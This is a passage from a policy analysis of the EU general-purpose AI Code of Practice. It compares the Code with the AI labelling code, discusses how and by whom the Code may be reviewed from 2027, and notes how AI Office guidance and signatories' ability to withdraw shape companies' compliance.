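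Differences between the two codes limit the comparison. The labelling rules affect a much wider range of organisations, including media companies and other users of AI tools as well as developers. It would have been difficult to single out a few dozen companies as the main addressees. About 190 organisations signed the labelling code before the legal duties began to apply, compared with 21 full signatories of the general-purpose Code. Companies may also find it easier, in front of outsiders, to discuss watermarks than weaknesses in their cybersecurity.

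The labelling process is still evidence that the Commission could publish minutes and a list of names while running a code of practice with many stakeholders.

### Who will be invited to update the Code

The AI Office has said it will review the general-purpose Code at least every two years. If the two years run from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. The office can also update the Code in response to new technology, new risks or experience with enforcing the Act.

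The plans for reviewing and updating the Code do not specify who would take part. In its questions and answers, the European Commission says that the AI Office may propose a "streamlined process" for this, and that signatories will receive any new text "for their consideration" and be invited to sign it. The passage does not mention the Plenary, the Chairs or a public consultation. That does not rule them out, since the passage is mainly about what signing involves. So far, though, only signatories have been told that they will see an updated text.

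A streamlined process could help small organisations. If the AI Office reopened only the energy exemption, for example, a group with two employees could comment on a few paragraphs instead of following four working groups for nine months. But the AI Office could also agree changes with the Taskforce first and then consult everyone else on a nearly finished text. Whether small organisations benefited would depend on when outsiders saw the first proposal and whether they could read signatories' comments on it.

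The AI Office can also influence what companies do by issuing guidance, without updating the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, illustrates in detail how much room there is for interpretation. It covers the commitment on responsibility for systemic risk within companies, under which providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and checking that the system works. It examines the wording and purpose of these requirements, compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a checklist for companies.

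A checklist like this could matter more to a company's compliance team than a small change to the Code. For instance, if it recommended that the people checking risk management be independent of those developing the model, companies might reorganise their staff without a new drafting round. Civil society organisations following the Code after 2025 therefore have to watch guidance and Taskforce summaries as well as wait for the next review.

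Providers will keep their strongest leverage in that review, because signatories can withdraw from the Code at any time and the AI Office will have to ask companies to sign again when the text changes. The AI Office could lose some current signatories if it makes the rules stricter.
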